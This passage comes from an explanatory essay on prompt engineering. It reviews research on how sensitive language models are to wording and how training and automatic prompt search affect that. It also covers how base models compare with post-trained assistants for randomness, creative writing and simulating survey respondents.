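Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring. In multiple-choice tests, scoring programs often compare the probabilities of the option labels as the next token instead of using the answer the model would write. A model about to write "The correct option is B" may give the token "B" little probability, and rewording the prompt can change that probability without changing the model's choice. Programs that extract answers from text make similar mistakes. The first version of Khan's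 extraction program took the last number, so it would read "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)" as 40. It misread about 15% of answers.

Hua and colleagues gave seven models twelve versions of each prompt and scored the answers with and without another language model as judge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when scored by label probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge model decided whether the answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (The paper also reports a range of 17 points under the judge, which is impossible with so small a deviation and may be a misprint for 1.7.) Using the judge also raised the average correlation between rankings of four open models under different wordings from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, where the scoring program could recognise equivalent expressions,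 rankings were stable under both methods.

This is a strong reply to claims about average scores but a weaker one for single questions, as the same paper's human check shows. People judged the answers to 50 questions from each of six tests, with all twelve wordings. The verdict was the same for every wording on 73% of the questions and changed with at least one wording on the other 27%. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, it changed on 48%. Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence of stability, but someone who needs a correct answer to one important question might not.

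Averages can hide such changes because gains and losses cancel. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with each of two wordings, as many as 40 questions could be right with one wording and wrong with the other. Sadrieh found that, on average across four models, 54% of the variability for individual examples came from the interaction between wording and example, meaning that a wording that helped with one question hurt with another. A single wording was rarely the best or the worst for every example. Advice on how to phrase a whole class of requests can therefore remove only part of the variation. Asking in several wordings and combining the answers can remove more, but the model has to run several times.

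Better scoring also leaves some disputes unresolved. In one of Choi's experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judged whether products were relevant to a search. Fine-tuning seemed to make it more sensitive to wording when it wrote its label freely, but this pattern did not appear when Choi compared the probabilities of the two labels. The model wrote a valid label more than 99.8% of the time, so unreadable answers cannot explain the difference.

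### Whether training makes models less sensitive

Instruction training can make a model more sensitive to wording, even though the training data contains requests in many wordings. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, fine-tuned five base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of instructions. The fine-tuned models were often more sensitive than their base models. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters became more sensitive with each of the three sets.

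The measure tracks how much the probability of a response changes when the prompt is paraphrased, misspelled or reformatted. It doesn't require extracting an answer, so the objection about rigid scoring does not apply. But it can rise even when no answer changes. The models tested also had much less post-training than a commercial assistant.

Instruction-following models may be sensitive to wording partly because of how they are usually trained. The training loss gives full weight to the response tokens and none to the request tokens. Chatterjee and colleagues varied both weights and found that lowering the weight on the response consistently reduced this sensitivity. They suspect that full weight encourages a model to memorise response patterns.

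Fine-tuning a model for one task can make it less sensitive to wording. Choi trained Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using one fixed instruction, and tested them on paraphrases of that instruction. Sensitivity fell by 54–71% in the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model was much less sensitive to begin with, and training did not reliably change that. Choi also cites work in which larger and instruction-trained models are less sensitive on average, while Sadrieh cites work in which neither size nor standard instruction training solves the problem. These findings probably differ because the studies used different models, tasks and measures, so there is no general answer yet.

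When a model is trained on many paraphrases of an instruction at once to make it less sensitive to wording, the paraphrases can produce conflicting updates. Sadrieh found that for 57% of the parameters, at least two wordings of the same instruction led to changes of opposite sign. Averaging these changes made the update about a fifth smaller. Two methods that resolve these conflicts nearly halved the variance for individual examples in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy.

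Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for a cause inside the network. Let Δh be the difference between the activations for two prompts with the same meaning, and g the gradient of the right answer's log probability with respect to the activation. For small differences,

change in log probability ≈ g · Δh, which is at most |g| × |Δh| in size.

In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the distance between the activations of equivalent prompts grew from near zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last, and this upper limit grew too. Image classifiers tend to do the opposite, bringing pictures of the same kind closer together as they process them, which would shrink the limit. A large limit allows a large change but doesn't show that one occurs, and the approximation is doubtful when activations are that far apart. Forcing the two activations to match at one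 layer did reduce sensitivity to wording, which is more direct evidence that the distance matters. The models had at most 4 billion parameters and many were base models, so the result may not carry over to large assistants.

Liu and Chu also found that the template around a question usually affected the next-token scores more than the question did. This is not necessarily a problem, because the template largely determines whether the next token should be a letter, a number or the start of a sentence.

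### Searching for a better prompt automatically

If the best wording is hard to predict, a program can search for it. Early methods include APE, ProTeGi and OPRO, which Choi describes as searching for better task instructions while the model's parameters stay fixed. Usually, one language model proposes instructions, a program scores each on examples with known answers, and the scores guide the next proposals.

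GEPA, a method from 2025, makes more use of information about failures. A language model reads records of the attempts, including any error messages, explains what went wrong and rewrites the prompt accordingly. The method also keeps several candidate prompts, including some that are best on only a few examples, and can combine lessons from them. This suits cases where no single wording is always best.

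An automated prompt search may raise a model's score by adding information that the first prompt left out, so a better score does not show that the model was sensitive to phrasing. One of Choi's instructions for judging search results asks only whether the passage answers the query. Another adds that a passage which only touches on the topic must count as irrelevant. A human judge would need to know that too, so it changes the task more than the wording. Reading a list of errors is a good way to find such unstated rules, and models will need them however capable they become.

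Automatic search needs labelled examples, so its results are not strictly zero-shot, for the reason Perez and his colleagues gave in 2021. The search also has to start again when the task changes, and Khan's results suggest that it may have to when the model changes. Choi cites evidence that prompt search and fine-tuning can each add to the other's gains.

### What the laboratories advise

Most of these experiments used models that are one or more generations old. The laboratories' own guides cover newer models, but they offer advice, not measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends shorter prompts that describe the outcome and consist mostly of information: what a good result looks like, which constraints matter, what evidence is available and what the answer should contain. It warns that older prompts often specify the process in too much detail, because earlier models needed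 more help, and that this can now add noise or make answers mechanical. The warning applies to Khan's rule-heavy prompt.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* similarly suggests using the move to a more capable model to reconsider which instructions are still necessary. Both companies still give advice on prompts, however. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, for example, links to a section of best practices for GPT-6 Astra.

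OpenAI again recommends starting prompts with a role definition, a practice people had dismissed as outdated, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*. This need not conflict with the small effects of roles in *Principled Personas*, which measured only whether answers were correct. OpenAI presents an explicit personality as a way to shape how a product behaves toward customers, and a role can do that without making the model's answers more accurate.

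Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers current models such as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, still lists examples among its techniques, along with clarity and tags that mark the parts of a prompt. The experiments on maths give no reason to stop using examples to show the wanted layout or tone, which may be easier than describing it.

Writing the start of the model's reply and letting the model continue is the technique still in use that most resembles Branwen's method for GPT-3. Anthropic's 2025 page *Prefill Claude's response* recommended it for skipping introductions, enforcing a data format and keeping a character consistent. An opening brace, for instance, makes the model go straight to the data. The technique did not work with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons at length before it replies.

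## Where base models are still steered by completion prompts

A base model has no assistant character to take instructions, so its users still write prompts much as Branwen did for GPT-3. A prefix such as URIAL can make it a passable assistant, but few people need that now. People use base models for output that is hard to get from an assistant with a single, consistent voice, such as unpredictable choices, unusual writing or the opinions of many different people.

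### How post-training narrows the output

Suppose a user asks for a random whole number from 0 to 10, and the model initially gives all eleven numbers the same probability. If labellers think 7 looks more random than the others, and its reward is 3β higher, the exp(r/β) factor in InstructGPT's training raises its probability from 9% to 67%. Concentrating probability like this helps when a question has one right answer, but here it makes the model's choice less random.

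In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) ran this test on the base version of Llama 3.1 and four instruction-following versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Meta trained one of the four, and the other three came from Tülu, a set of open training recipes. Each model produced 1,500 numbers. By a standard measure, the instruction-following models' numbers were roughly ten times further from an even spread than the base models' numbers, and Meta's version answered 7 most of the time. The base models also favoured 7 slightly, so post-training seems to have magnified a bias they had learned from people. Changing the temperature did not remove the problem.

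When the prompt asked for ten numbers at once, three of the four trained 70-billion-parameter models spread their choices more evenly than the base model did, but they did so by avoiding repeats. The base model's sequences most often contained three repeats, as random sequences of this length do. The trained models' sequences most often contained none, which happens in about one in 650 random sequences.

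West and Potts also had the models play rock-paper-scissors and a form of hide-and-seek against a program that could read their probabilities and always countered the most likely move. The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Player | Rock-paper-scissors, wins minus losses (percentage points) | Hide-and-seek, rounds won |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 86% |
| Base model | −15 | 76% |
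| Tülu, trained on demonstrations | −21 | 53% |
| Tülu, trained on preferences | −34 | 35% |
| Tülu, full recipe | −34 | 33% |
| Meta's instruction-following version | −50 | 31% |

A real opponent could not see the model's probabilities and would therefore gain less. An assistant that can run code could also call a random number generator. So the games are more useful for measuring variety than as a reason to use a base model to play them.

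The evidence for creative writing is thinner. Human judges compared four-line poems by the base model and two of the trained models on four everyday topics. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on all four, a result with about a 1 in 81 chance if the three models were equally likely to win. It never wrote the most pleasant poem and wrote the judges' favourite only once. The judges' preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Since post-training often rewards what such judges prefer, it would tend to produce pleasant and predictable verse.

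### Survey respondents with life stories

Researchers also use language models as stand-ins for people in surveys. The usual method is to describe a person to an assistant model and tell it to answer as that person would. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, argues that a base model suits the task better, because it learned from a vast number of authors and a prefix can select one of them. The prefix is a life story that a base model wrote itself. The method, called Anthology, first appeared in a 2024 paper by Suhong Moon, Kang and others, and has four steps:

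1. Give a base model the words "Tell me about yourself" as an interview question, and let it write the answer at a temperature of 1. Repeat this to collect about 10,000 stories.
2. Put each story before questions about age, education, income and so on. Ask each question several times, because a story may leave the answer open.
3. Match each real respondent to a story whose narrator tends to give the same answers.
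4. Add the respondent's demographic details to the story and ask the survey questions in their original wording, keeping earlier answers in the prefix.

The matching score is a product of probabilities. If a narrator answers "30–49" 80% of the time, "female" 90% and "college graduate" 50%, the score for a 40-year-old woman with a degree is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36. The stories also include details that a list of traits would leave out. One narrator, now over 60, remembers going to school hungry while their mother spent the grocery money on roses.

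Kang compared the simulated answers with surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and human answers for a 2016 survey on food and medicine. This distance measures how much probability would have to move along the answer scale, and how far, for the simulated results to match the human ones. Two random halves of the real respondents were 0.057 apart.

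| Model | Short biography | List of traits | Life story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.254 | 0.238 | 0.227 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-following | 0.462 | 0.422 | 0.413 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.260 | 0.347 | 0.247 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, instruction-following | 0.532 | 0.567 | 0.472 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.454 | 0.432 | 0.416 |

The choice of model mattered far more than the life story. A large base model given a bare list of traits did much better than its instruction-following version given a story. The small base model did about as badly as the large instruction-following Llama, so being a base model is not enough to do well. Even the best result differed from the real answers four times as much as one half of the respondents differed from the other. On two further surveys, life stories worked better than both short descriptions with Llama 3 70B, but worse than the short biography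 with Mixtral.

Longer stories helped more. Kang later had base models answer a series of questions from an oral-history project, which made the average story about five times as long. An instruction-following model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones or drifted into web code. In one test, this filter reduced the distance between simulated and human answers by 41% for simulated Democrats and 54% for simulated Republicans.

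These longer stories were tested on political hostility. In Pew's data, Democrats rated their own party 1.63 points higher than Republicans rated it. A Mistral base model gave a gap of 0.05 when prompted with a list of traits and 1.02 when prompted with a long story. GPT-4o, working from expert-style summaries of a person's story, came closer at 1.26, but its answers varied too little between simulated people. The reported effect sizes imply a standard deviation of about 0.35 for its answers, compared with 0.74 for real people's answers.

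### Stereotypes and other objections

A researcher who needs only the overall percentages may do better to ask an assistant for them. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared asking models for the percentages directly with having them answer as individuals, using 59 economic questions from Pew and three base models with their post-trained versions. When the models answered as individuals, the base models' average distance from the real results was 0.42 to 0.46, and the post-trained models' was 0.57 to 0.70. Spreading the answers evenly over the options would give a distance of 0.58. But when the prompt asked for the percentages directly, the distance was 0.35 for the largest post-trained model and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.6.

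The same experiment bears on the worry that simulated people are stereotypes. Post-trained models made the differences between groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, about twice as large as they really are. Base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size, a smaller distortion. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model may be simulating an assistant who is playing the respondent, but they acknowledge the simpler explanation that post-training makes the output less varied. The base models' advantage also depends on the question. *SimBench* (2025) found that base models were more accurate on questions where people disagree, and instruction-following models were more accurate where most people agree.

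*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reports that base models gave many more invalid survey answers than instruction-following models did. Base models also inherit the biases of the web. When Llama 3 70B was prompted with life stories, its answers were further from the real ones for people aged 65 and over (a distance of 0.303) than for people under 50 (0.200). Kang also reports weaker results for conservatives. Pew ran the surveys years before the models' release, so some of the agreement could come from published results in the training text. Kang recommends treating simulations as pilot studies and confirming any important finding with real people.

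### Steering by choosing among continuations

Developers also use simulated people to test chatbots, and an assistant model can be too cooperative in that role. In one of Kang's examples, a simulated traveller had a private list of preferences, and a travel agent opened with "Hi, how are you doing today?" The base model replied that it was doing great, while the instruction-following model immediately asked for places with outdoor seating and Covid precautions.

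Base models sometimes wander off the subject. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), Kang, Wright and colleagues therefore have a base model write several candidate replies and an instruction-following model pick one without rewriting it. They tested how far the order in which speakers make requests, give information and so on diverged from that in human dialogue. The combination scored 0.28, base models alone about 0.33, and instruction-following models alone between 0.32 and 0.39.

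Loom, a tool that janus built for GPT-3, lets a person steer the model by choosing among its continuations. The user writes a prefix and sets the number and length of the continuations, which Loom displays as branches of a tree. The user picks one to extend, and it becomes part of the prefix. They can return to an earlier fork at any time. When janus used Loom to write fiction, they chose dreamlike branches until the model became likely to produce more of them, and the characters began to suspect that an incoherent AI was simulating them.

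If 30% of continuations are good enough to keep, a single run of five passages will be good throughout only 0.2% of the time. A Loom user who generates eight branches at every step will find a good one all five times in 74% of attempts. The method needs varied branches, so base models suit it well. A text made with Loom is poor evidence of what the model would write unaided, because much of the quality may come from the person choosing.

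### Base models in 2026

Developers do not release the base models behind the strongest assistants, so Grief-Albert and colleagues could not check whether their results hold for the leading models. Many open base models are available, however, including versions of Qwen3, Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

The meaning of "base" has also become less clear. According to VentureBeat, developers typically add instruction data in the later phases of pretraining, so a model can be trained on many requests with helpful answers before post-training begins. *Trinity Large* describes two base versions of a model with about 400 billion parameters, which the American company Arcee AI released in January 2026. TrueBase is a checkpoint from 10 trillion tokens into pretraining, before any instruction data was added. The other version completed all 17 trillion tokens, and Arcee AI considers it the better model.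 Someone who wants a base model without instruction data therefore has to accept one with less training. Running West and Potts' tests on both versions would help show whether late pretraining already reduces variety.

Ordinary web text now also contains chatbot conversations, but the available evidence suggests that these have not made the assistant a base model's default character. *Story Imprinting* (2026) needed a few-shot prompt to get an assistant from DeepSeek-V3.1 Base. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) followed OLMo 2 models with at most 1.4 billion parameters through training. Their pretraining text included assistant conversations, but they spoke as an AI by default only after fine-tuning on demonstrations. Without the chat format, the fine-tuned models largely went back to describing themselves as the base model had. Larger models may learn more from the same conversations.

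Base models already show some assistant-like behaviour. In one set of tests, they refused 48% of harmful requests and only 3% of harmless ones, while chat models refused 90% and 3%. Base models need not have learned this from chatbot transcripts, since a decent person would refuse many of the same requests. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) supports this reading. It links the assistant direction in base models to helpful human characters and suggests that the association with being an AI comes largely from post-training.
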